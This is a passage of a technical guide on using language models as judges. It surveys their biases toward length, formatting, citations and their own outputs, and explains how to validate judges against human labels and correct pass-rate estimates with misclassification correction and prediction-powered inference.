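Longer answers often contain more information, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Soumik tested this with 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the −0.12 could be chance, but clearly no single correction suits every judge.

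Length alone isn't enough to sway a judge. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini marked down obvious padding but always preferred an answer with empty elaboration that sounded authoritative.

#### Style

Judges can learn to associate tidy formatting with quality in the same way. Soumik compared answers in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) with the same content in plain prose. The preference for markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was larger than the length bias for every judge except Llama. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. So the judges' preference doesn't just reflect better readability, though two people are a small sample.

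Formatting matters most when the content is equally good. When Yin and colleagues gave wrong answers a professional layout and left the right ones plain, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 97.6% of the time. That fell to 78.8% when the wrong answers carried invented citations. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* that, on one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose an answer with source labels over the same answer without them 86% of the time. A judge might therefore favor a support draft that mentions "section 4.2 of our returns policy", whether or not section 4.2 supports it.

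#### Its own work

The usual explanation for self-preference, summarised in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), is that a model's rating of a text depends partly on the probability it assigns to that text, which is high by construction for its own writing. The effect can extend to related models, since a model trained on another's output may write in a style that the other rates highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that style and training data influence the bias.

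Self-preference is difficult to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that are good at a task are generally accurate judges of it too. Yang and colleagues therefore used only pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equally good. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the rate at which it chose an arbitrary other model's answer in similar pairs.

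Of 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. A model's bias had no clear relationship to the quality of its answers. The method depends on the two scoring models. If they underrate a model's answers, its justified preference for them looks like bias. On deliberately hard cases, the scoring models agreed with human experts about 80% of the time on whether two answers were equally good.

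*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a more uniform result for medical questions. All eight judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, favored their own answers, placing them 1.22 ranks higher on average than the other judges did. The disagreement between studies could come from the models, the subject or the method. This study compared each judge with the other judges and not with a baseline of equally good answers. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible default, but a team can't tell from a model's name or general ability whether it will favor its own work.

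### Which remedies work

**Order swapping** is the standard remedy for position bias. The judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if its verdicts conflict. In Soumik's tests, this doubled the cost and raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on ordinary pairs. On 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other looked attractive, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11 points, because none of those pairs was labeled a tie and every conflict counted as a mistake. A team can avoid this loss by sending conflicting verdicts to a person. Swapping does not correct a bias toward longer answers. In Xu and colleagues' tests, judges that favored elaborate answers were exactly as accurate with swapping as without it.

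**Using several judges** helps to the extent that their biases differ. A panel could mix judges that favor long answers with judges that don't, or exclude each model from grading its own work. But any three of Soumik's five judges include at least two that strongly prefer markdown, so a majority vote would mostly keep that preference. Soumik also cites a 2025 study by Chiyu Ma and colleagues in which adding perspectives amplified some biases.

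**Warnings and self-review** are cheap to add. Yin and colleagues either told the judge about a specific bias beforehand, or had it examine its own verdict for that bias and then decide again. Self-review improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. Warnings were less consistent overall but better against invented citations:

| Share of right answers chosen when wrong ones had invented citations | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-review |
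|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

During self-review, Claude Opus 4.6 often identified a citation as fake but still described its original verdict as unbiased. Self-review corrected 28 of the model's 106 mistakes, while a warning in advance corrected 62.

**Judging one quality at a time** reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% when Yang and colleagues tried it on four strongly biased models, though more than half of the improvement came from one model. The judge picked the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these won overall. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict, without separating the qualities, sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

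### When removing a bias blunts the judge

In the citation test, the invented citations were always on the wrong answers. A judge that penalized every citation would therefore get a perfect score, even if it also marked down good answers with real sources.

To test for this kind of damage, Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but one gave the full chain of evidence in plain text, while the other had source labels and left out or weakened a step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it every time. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 progressively stricter instructions to ignore citations. The strictest version required a tie unless the answers differed in correctness. With that version, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time and called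 nearly everything else a tie.

That version was a deliberate stress test, but a milder one that told judges to put correctness first also hurt their performance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%. Sonnet called ties on 42% of the pairs and DeepSeek on 33%, compared with 9% for people. Only about one in seven of the models' ties matched a human one. All the judges still rejected plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would have missed the problem. An "unknown" option could fail in the same way.

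The researchers recovered most of the judges' lost ability by splitting the work. One model call rewrote both answers in a neutral format that kept the evidence but dropped the citation style, and another compared the rewritten answers. The judges then chose the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time, but this cost five to six times as much as a single call. The first call also recorded missing evidence explicitly, so it did part of the judging.

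Statistical corrections for length have a related weakness. Xu and colleagues write the probability that a judge prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b as

P = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ)

where σ turns any number into a probability, θ is an answer's quality, x its length, c the weight the judge gives to length, and κ its preference for the first position. Now add δx to every θ and subtract δ from c. Every probability stays the same. The verdicts therefore fit "this judge rewards length" and "the longer answers are better" equally well, and more comparisons can't settle which is true. (They can reveal κ, because the same pair appears in both orders.) A correction that uses only the judge's verdicts has to assume that length and quality are unrelated.

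The correction can recover the right ranking if that assumption holds, but otherwise it removes real quality differences from the scores. On a set of news summaries where people rated longer ones higher, the method found 52% of the best summaries without the length correction and 43% with it.

A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if the corrected scores agreed with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With ten or more comparisons, this rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trials, although these covered only 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate for a new set could be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many useful corrections. With ten comparisons, it applied the correction only 34% of the time when it would have helped.

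The company can measure how its own judge reacts to length or courtesy by changing only that feature. It could take 50 drafts, have a model write a more courteous version of each with the same facts, and run the judge on both. The 100 judge labels cost $1, and having a person confirm that the facts match costs about $250. If the courteous versions pass more often on the criterion about unanswered questions, the judge is biased, because being more courteous doesn't answer any more questions. On a criterion for tone, the company might want the courteous versions to pass more often, and it would need its reviewers' labels to determine whether the judge rewards courtesy too much.

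## Testing the judge against people

The rewritten drafts show how the judge reacts to courtesy, but not how often its verdicts are right. To find that out, the support company needs drafts that both its reviewers and the judge have graded. It picks 200 drafts at random, leaving out any that it used to write or tune the judge's prompt. Human labels for them cost $1,000, and judge labels cost $2. The judge in this test is the lenient one from earlier sections, which gives each draft one overall verdict. (The company could test the combined verdict of several single-criterion judges in the same way.)

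Suppose that the reviewers' labels are correct and that exactly half of the drafts are good:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bad drafts | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that a judge passes, which is 0.90 here. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, which is 0.70. The judge agrees with the reviewers on 90 + 70 = 160 drafts, or 80%. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reviewers' is 0.61, and its square is 0.375. The squared correlation determines how much the judge's labels add when the company combines them with human labels.

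Agreement, kappa and the squared correlation don't depend on which way the judge errs. A strict judge that passed 70 of the good drafts and 10 of the bad ones would get the same 80%, 0.60 and 0.375, but it would put the pass rate at 40% instead of 60%. The company should therefore record sensitivity and specificity separately.

### From error rates to pass rates

If p is the true pass rate, the judge passes this share of drafts:

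judged pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.60p

| True pass rate | Judged pass rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

Every difference measured by the judge is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.60 here. This is why the 10-point gain in the earlier example, from 50% to 60%, looked like 6 points.

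The judge's score is too high when the true pass rate is below 75%. Above that rate, the judge wrongly fails more good drafts than it wrongly passes bad ones, so its score is too low. If the company released a version only when the judge passed at least 90% of its drafts, even a version whose drafts were all good would barely qualify.

The formula also explains how the earlier version could gain 6 points when it became more courteous but no more accurate. This would happen if the judge's specificity on the new drafts fell from 0.70 to 0.58, because 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.66.

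### When failures are rare

A judge's "fail" verdicts become less reliable as the product improves. If 950 of 1,000 drafts are good, this judge fails 95 of the good drafts and 35 of the 50 bad ones, so only 27% of the drafts it fails are actually bad. That share can be far lower when problems are rarer.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, uses 21 judges to watch for failures of safety, tone, teaching value and format. At first, only 0.6% of the outputs they flagged were real failures, so analysts had to read about 170 flags to find one. The company then softened the rubrics, chose the best model for each judge separately, and flagged an output only if a judge failed it on every repeated run. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%.

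Judges with stricter conditions for flagging usually miss more real failures. Russell checked for this with synthetic, egregious failures, and the judges still caught all of them. This is reassuring about the worst cases but is little evidence about subtler ones.

Other judges are too lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes 14 models that judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. The models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but were much worse at catching invalid feedback. A majority vote only reduced the largest error in the resulting estimates from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. AICET was right to make rejection easier, just as MagicSchool was right to make it harder for its own judges. A team has to measure both error rates to know which change its judge needs.

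Raw agreement hides such faults when nearly everything is good. In a set of 95 good drafts and 5 bad ones, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time, but its specificity and kappa are both zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot questions from the 2023 study of GPT-4 as a judge. They note that judge validation usually relies on raw agreement.

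### How many labels the test needs

The estimate of specificity from 100 bad drafts has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the estimate of sensitivity from 100 good drafts has a margin of about 6. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends a much smaller test, with 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. If 20 of 40 examples were bad and the measured specificity was 0.70, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.90. A test of that size is worth doing early because it will expose a hopeless judge for $200, but it is too small to measure the error rates of a decent one. A judge that agreed with people on all 30 drafts in a test could still have a true error rate of about 10%.

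If bad drafts are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure the judge's specificity. The company could have people label 100 drafts that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, then weight each group by its share of ordinary traffic. Simply adding failed drafts to the random sample would overstate specificity, because the judge's specificity on those drafts is 100% by definition.

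Choosing carefully which drafts people label can also make a small set of labels more useful. *Metric Match* draws 20 random subsets of the drafts and measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each one. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the error in the estimated human–judge agreement by 18.7% on average, compared with labelling a random subset. But the chosen subset is not a random sample, so its labels are a poor basis for correcting the judge's scores.

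Reviewers' mistakes make the judge look worse than it is if they are unrelated to the judge's mistakes. Suppose the company uses one reviewer per draft, who is right 93.6% of the time, as in the earlier calculation of the human ceiling. Measured agreement then falls from 80% to 76%, measured sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.86 and measured specificity from 0.70 to 0.66. If the reviewer and the judge make the same mistakes, the judge looks better than it is. Adding a second reviewer, with a senior colleague to settle disagreements, reduces both problems.

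### Single outputs and whole systems

So far the test has measured item-level agreement, which is how often the judge and people give the same verdict on a single output. System-level agreement is how often they agree about which of two systems is better, and a judge can score high on one measure and low on the other.

A judge that is too unreliable to decide whether a particular draft should go to a customer can still identify the better of two versions, because random mistakes on single drafts largely cancel out over thousands of them. For example, a judge that passes 60% of good drafts and 40% of bad ones has a kappa of only 0.20. It would pass 50% of drafts from a version with a true pass rate of 50%, and 52% from a version with a true pass rate of 60%. With 10,000 drafts from each version, at a total cost of $200, it would still put the better version ahead more than 99% of the time,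 as long as it treated both versions alike.

Machine translation has the largest body of evidence on system-level agreement. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) compared automatic metrics with 2.3 million human ratings that Microsoft had collected for 4,380 translation systems. Paid bilingual raters scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100. For every pair of systems rated under the same conditions, the researchers checked whether a metric favored the system with the higher average human score. The best metric was COMET, which uses a language model trained on human ratings. BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, did much worse:

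| Pairs of systems | Number | COMET right | BLEU right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Clear human preference (p below 0.05) | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Very strong human preference (p below 0.001) | 1,176 | 99.2% | 94.6% |
| Clear but not very strong preference (p from 0.001 to 0.05) | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |

(A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good.)

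The figures for all pairs understate the metrics' accuracy, because many of those systems were about equally good and the human ranking was partly luck. The last row is probably the most relevant to developers, whose changes usually bring real but modest gains. In those cases BLEU was wrong about a quarter of the time. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that relying on BLEU alone had led to bad decisions about which systems to deploy.

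A metric that is accurate on one kind of text may not be accurate on another. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions, BLEU matched the human preference in 61.5% of the pairs where people clearly preferred one system, compared with 93.6% for COMET, though there were only 78 such pairs.

More recently, the organisers of WMT's 2025 shared task on automatic evaluation reported that large language models did well at ranking systems, but that older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference were better at scoring individual segments. A team choosing between releases could therefore reasonably pick a different grader from a team filtering single translations.

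The support company can't measure system-level agreement the way Microsoft did, because it has only a handful of versions. Even if the judge had picked the same winner as people in ten out of ten past comparisons, its true accuracy could be as low as 74%. A more practical test is to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each version and see whether they differ between versions, but this also takes a lot of labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.70 to 0.58, the company would need about 250 bad drafts from each version. At a pass rate of 50%, it would have to label about 1,000 drafts across the two versions, which would cost $5,000.

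### Could the judge replace a reviewer?

A team may also want to know whether a judge is good enough to take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that agreement scores can't settle this, because nobody has established how high a score has to be. Their test compares the judge with individual people instead:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 outputs.
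2. Set one person aside. For each output, check whether that person's label or the judge's is closer to the labels of the remaining people. The closer one wins the output, and in a tie both get credit.
3. Work out the share of outputs on which the judge won or tied, and the same share for the person.
4. Choose an allowance, ε, for the money and time the judge saves. The recommended values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then run a statistical test of whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus ε.
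5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose three support specialists label 100 drafts, at a cost of $1,500. The company compares the judge and the first specialist with the other two specialists. The judge is closer to them on 8 drafts, the first specialist is closer on 14, and they tie on 78. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.86 and the specialist's is 0.92. With ε at 0.2, the judge easily passes against this specialist. With ε at 0.1, it fails, because the true gap could still plausibly be more than 0.1. Since the choice of ε can decide the result, the company should set it before seeing the data.

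Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets with between 3 and 13 annotators each. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one technique. This count is generous, since a team normally tests one or two judges, not every combination. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, while step-by-step reasoning and combining several judges didn't bring similar gains.

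*AltRA-Test* (2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every output, which few real datasets meet. It repeatedly resamples the outputs, draws a few human labels for each one, and replaces one of those labels with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed panels agree about as well as the all-human ones. About 100 outputs are often enough. Models passed in about half of the set-ups with real data, and the result depended mainly on the task.

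OpenAI made a similar comparison with doctors for HealthBench, its 2025 test of how well models answer health questions. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped to write its rubrics. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To test this grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions for 34 widely used criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even if one is much rarer. (The support company's judge would score 0.80 on its own 200 drafts.) GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven subject areas, and was above the 33rd percentile of physicians in all of them. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other, at 66% against 71%.

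HealthBench's grader had an easier task than GDPval's, because deciding whether an answer tells the user to seek emergency care is simpler than choosing between two long pieces of professional work. Neither HealthBench's comparison nor the alternative annotator test measures whether a judge's errors favor particular systems. A judge might make as many mistakes as a reviewer, but if the judge's mistakes mostly benefit the new version, replacing the reviewer would change the company's conclusions.

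### Asking the same judge twice, or another judge

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges, which combines expensive human labels with cheaper checks. Under the guidance, teams should run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores are stable. They should also compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a chance-corrected measure because a lenient judge can look accurate on a test set of mostly good outputs. Finally, they should use a separate judge for each criterion and at least two different models to judge each output.

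The repeated runs usefully add to the 200-draft test. Running the company's judge on those drafts five times would cost $10, and Google suggests that large swings indicate an ambiguous rubric. But a stable judge can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet the correlation with the average of nine human raters was only 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.34 for Qwen.

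The human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so disagreement among people can't explain the judges' poor results. LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average and Qwen's nearly 10. Both are weak judges by current standards, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, so the figures don't indicate how well a frontier model would judge. But with any judge, repeating a run reveals random variation but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

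According to Lagonsin, Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. Disagreement is a good reason to look at a draft, but agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right. If two judges each pass 30% of bad drafts, both will pass the same bad draft 9% of the time if their mistakes are independent, and up to 30% of the time if their mistakes overlap. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. But two perfect judges would also agree every time, so teams need labels from outside the panel to tell whether judges agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

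### High agreement and false findings

Researchers who do collect human labels often use them only to check the judge beforehand. They report high agreement on a small sample, then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's raw scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice in simulations for the evalstats software library. He simulated comparisons between equally good groups of outputs, varied the judge's biases and random noise, and counted how often standard tests found a difference. At a 5% significance threshold, they should find one 5% of the time.

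On rating scales, such as scores from 1 to 5, most agreement measures were falsely reassuring. The false-positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

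A judge that agrees more closely with people can be more misleading, partly because random noise lowers agreement but also makes a statistical test less likely to find a difference. Suppose that human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and that the judge adds 0.2 points to every output from the new version. If the judge's random errors also have a standard deviation of 1 point, its correlation with people is about 0.71. With 200 outputs per version, an ordinary test wrongly finds a difference about 29% of the time. If the standard deviation of the random errors falls to 0.2 points, the correlation rises to 0.98, but the false-positive rate also rises, to 50%, because there is less noise to obscure the bias.

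A small, consistent bias in the judge has little effect on agreement measures. Adding the same amount to every judge score doesn't change the correlation with people's scores. Some versions of kappa for rating scales square the gap between two scores, so a gap of half a point counts a quarter as much as a gap of one point. People's scores typically vary between outputs by much more than the size of the judge's bias, and this variation dominates the agreement figure. But when a researcher compares the average scores of two versions, most of the variation cancels out and the bias remains.

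The same can happen with pass/fail verdicts. Suppose half the drafts from each version are good, and the judge's only fault is that it passes 10% of the new version's bad drafts. On a test set split equally between the two versions, the judge agrees with people on 97.5% of drafts and has a kappa of 0.95. It scores the old version at 50% and the new one at 55%. With 1,565 drafts per version, the sample size calculated earlier for detecting a true 5-point gain, the company would find a statistically significant improvement about 80% of the time, even though the versions are equally good. With 10,000 drafts per version, it would find one almost every time.

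A human check of ordinary size could easily miss this fault. In a test with 50 bad drafts from each version, the judge would typically pass about five from the new version and none from the old. A standard test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.056, so a careful team might conclude that the judge treats both versions alike.

Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had given the four topics similar average scores (p = 0.47). He had a panel of six models, each from a different provider, score the same essays, and averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement. But the panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Even with six providers, the panel overrated essays about being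 busy by 0.15 points and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06, on a scale from 1 to 5.

A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In an example with synthetic data, a student tells an AI product to write shorter, plainer feedback. The true improvement is 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favors longer feedback, so its scores show a drop of 0.08 points. The judge's agreement with the student's own labels is 0.83, high enough that the student might trust it and drop a change that worked.

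The simulations can't show how often real comparisons go wrong, because that depends on how often real judges favor one system over another and by how much. Arawjo based the simulated biases on known faults, such as a preference for long answers, but chose their sizes himself. When the simulated judge had no bias, the false positive rate stayed at the normal 5%.

Human labels can help to find out what the judge is rewarding. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model a judge's underlying score for an output as

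judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × formatting + …

with one term for each feature that might sway the judge. If γ₁ is clearly different from zero, the judge treats length differently from the way people do. The human labels supply the reference that a length correction based only on the judge's verdicts lacks. But the method can detect only the features that the team thought to include. Correcting the judge's scores with a random sample of human labels doesn't require the team to know the cause of the errors.

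## Combining human and judge labels in one estimate

The support company runs its judge on 2,000 ordinary drafts, which costs $20, and the judge passes 60% of them. For another $1,000, reviewers label a random 200 of the 2,000, which form the calibration set. Suppose that, as in the earlier test of the judge, the reviewers pass 100 of the 200, and the judge passes 90 of those 100 and 30 of the other 100.

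The company now has two estimates of the pass rate. The judge's 60% has a margin of error of 2 points, but it is 10 points too high. The reviewers' 50% is right on average but has a margin of 6.9 points. Statisticians have two standard ways to combine the labels, and the better one depends on where the human labels came from.

### Working backwards from the judge's error rates

As before, the judged pass rate is sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p), where p is the true pass rate. Solving for p gives the misclassification correction:

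p = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which flag some healthy people and miss some sick ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and derives its margin of error.

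The numerator subtracts the 30% of drafts that the judge would pass even if every draft were bad. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder, because the judge's pass rate moves by only 0.6 points for each point of change in the true share of good drafts. This also multiplies the random errors by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad drafts equally often, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

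Write j for the judged pass rate, s for sensitivity, c for specificity, N for the number of judged drafts, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of good and bad drafts in the calibration set. The standard error is then

√[ j(1 − j)/N + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

The three terms under the square root are 0.00012, 0.000525 and 0.000225, so the standard error is 4.9 points and the 95% margin is 9.6 points. Only the first term depends on the number of judge labels, and it is 14% of their sum, so even a million judge labels would leave a margin of about 9 points.

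Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the company's. Each simulation used 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels, and they ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true pass rates. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few pass rates where the judge's two kinds of error roughly cancel out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

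### Adding back the average gap

The other method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023. It starts from an identity that holds for any judge, however bad:

average human verdict = average judge verdict + average of (human verdict − judge verdict)

The company can estimate the first term on the right from all 2,000 drafts and the second from the 200 that have both labels. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the gap is +1 for the 10 good drafts that the judge failed, −1 for the 30 bad drafts that it passed, and 0 for the other 160. The average gap is −20/200 = −0.10, so the corrected pass rate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

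This estimate is unbiased if the 200 drafts are a random sample of the 2,000, because the average gap in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the average gap across all 2,000. It is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone if the gap varies less from draft to draft than the human verdict does. With a poor judge, the gap can vary more than the human verdict, and using the judge's labels then makes the estimate less precise.

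A refined version, known as PPI++, prevents this by putting a weight w on the judge:

estimate = human average on the 200 + w × (judge average on all 2,000 − judge average on the 200)

The term in brackets shows whether the 200 drafts were unusually easy or hard by the judge's standards. Suppose the judge had passed 55% of the 200 but 60% of all 2,000. The reviewers' sample was probably slightly hard, so the estimate should move up from their average. Setting w = 1 moves it up by the full 5 points, as in the unweighted method, while setting w = 0 leaves it at the reviewers' average.

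The best weight is the covariance between human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. For pass/fail labels, this equals the share of good drafts among those the judge passes, minus the share among those it fails. Here that is 90/120 − 10/80 = 0.625, so if the judge's pass rate is 5 points lower on the human-labeled sample than on the full set, the estimate should move up by about 3 points.

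### Which correction fits which labels

The margins for the company's 2,000 judged drafts and 200 human labels are as follows:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 60% | 2.1 points |
| Misclassification correction | 50% | 9.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 50% | 6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 0.625 | 50% | 5.6 points |

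The misclassification correction gives a wider margin of error than ignoring the judge, because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates and not the fact that the reviewers passed half of a random sample. Its formula treats the calibration drafts as separate from the 2,000. Allowing for the overlap narrows the margin to about 8.8 points, which is still worse than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples when the human labels are a random sample of the outputs. They also show that, for pass/fail labels, the weighted version reaches the lowest variance possible.

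The advantage disappears when the labeled drafts come from a different population than the drafts being evaluated. Suppose the company reuses its 200 old labels for a new version whose true pass rate is 80%. The judge passes 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 78% of the new drafts. The misclassification correction recovers the true rate of (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60 = 80%. Unweighted prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 10-point gap between the judge's and reviewers' pass rates and gives 68%. The weighted version gives about 61%, because it starts from the reviewers' 50% pass rate for the old version and adds only 0.625 of the 18-point rise in the judge's pass rate.

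Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they fixed the true pass rate at 50% and varied the pass rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The misclassification correction stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference became biased. This matters because teams often label a calibration set once and keep using it as new outputs arrive.

But the misclassification correction also fails if the judge's error rates change. The company's more courteous version had a true pass rate of 50%, but the judge's specificity had fallen, so it passed 66% of the drafts. With the old error rates, the correction lowers 66% to 60%. The old version's corrected rate is 50%, so the correction increases the false gain from 6 points to 10. With 200 fresh labels from the courteous version, prediction-powered inference would find an average gap of −16 points and recover the true 50%.

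So the company should use weighted prediction-powered inference whenever it can label a fresh random sample from the version it is evaluating. If it has only old labels, it can fall back on the misclassification correction, provided it has good reason to think the judge still makes the same mistakes, for example when it tracks one unchanged version from week to week. The correction is more precise for comparing weeks than its wide margin suggests, because any error in the measured specificity shifts every week's estimate by about the same amount and cancels in the comparison. With 2,000 judged drafts a week, the margin for a small change between weeks is about 5 points.

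### Judges that cost precision

A team with a budget for human labels can use them to calibrate a judge or to estimate the pass rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the misclassification correction gives the better estimate, assuming the same number of human labels either way and unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true pass rate is 50%, both have to exceed about 85%. The threshold is higher at other pass rates. With a judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad outputs, the correction is better only when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

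The researchers then tested seven judges on comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They treated the votes as correct. None of the seven judges improved on using human labels alone, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of model comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini improved on human labels alone, so the task matters at least as much as the judge.

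Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, ran a similar comparison on multiple-choice questions, where the right answers are known. Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and evaluated model. Calibrating the judge needed fewer labels than direct checking in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

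The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, where each human label was as informative as 1.45 labels in direct checking. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge required four times as many human labels as direct checking. About 80% of GPT-5.5's answers are correct, so a judge can be accurate by accepting most of them, even if it can't tell which are wrong.

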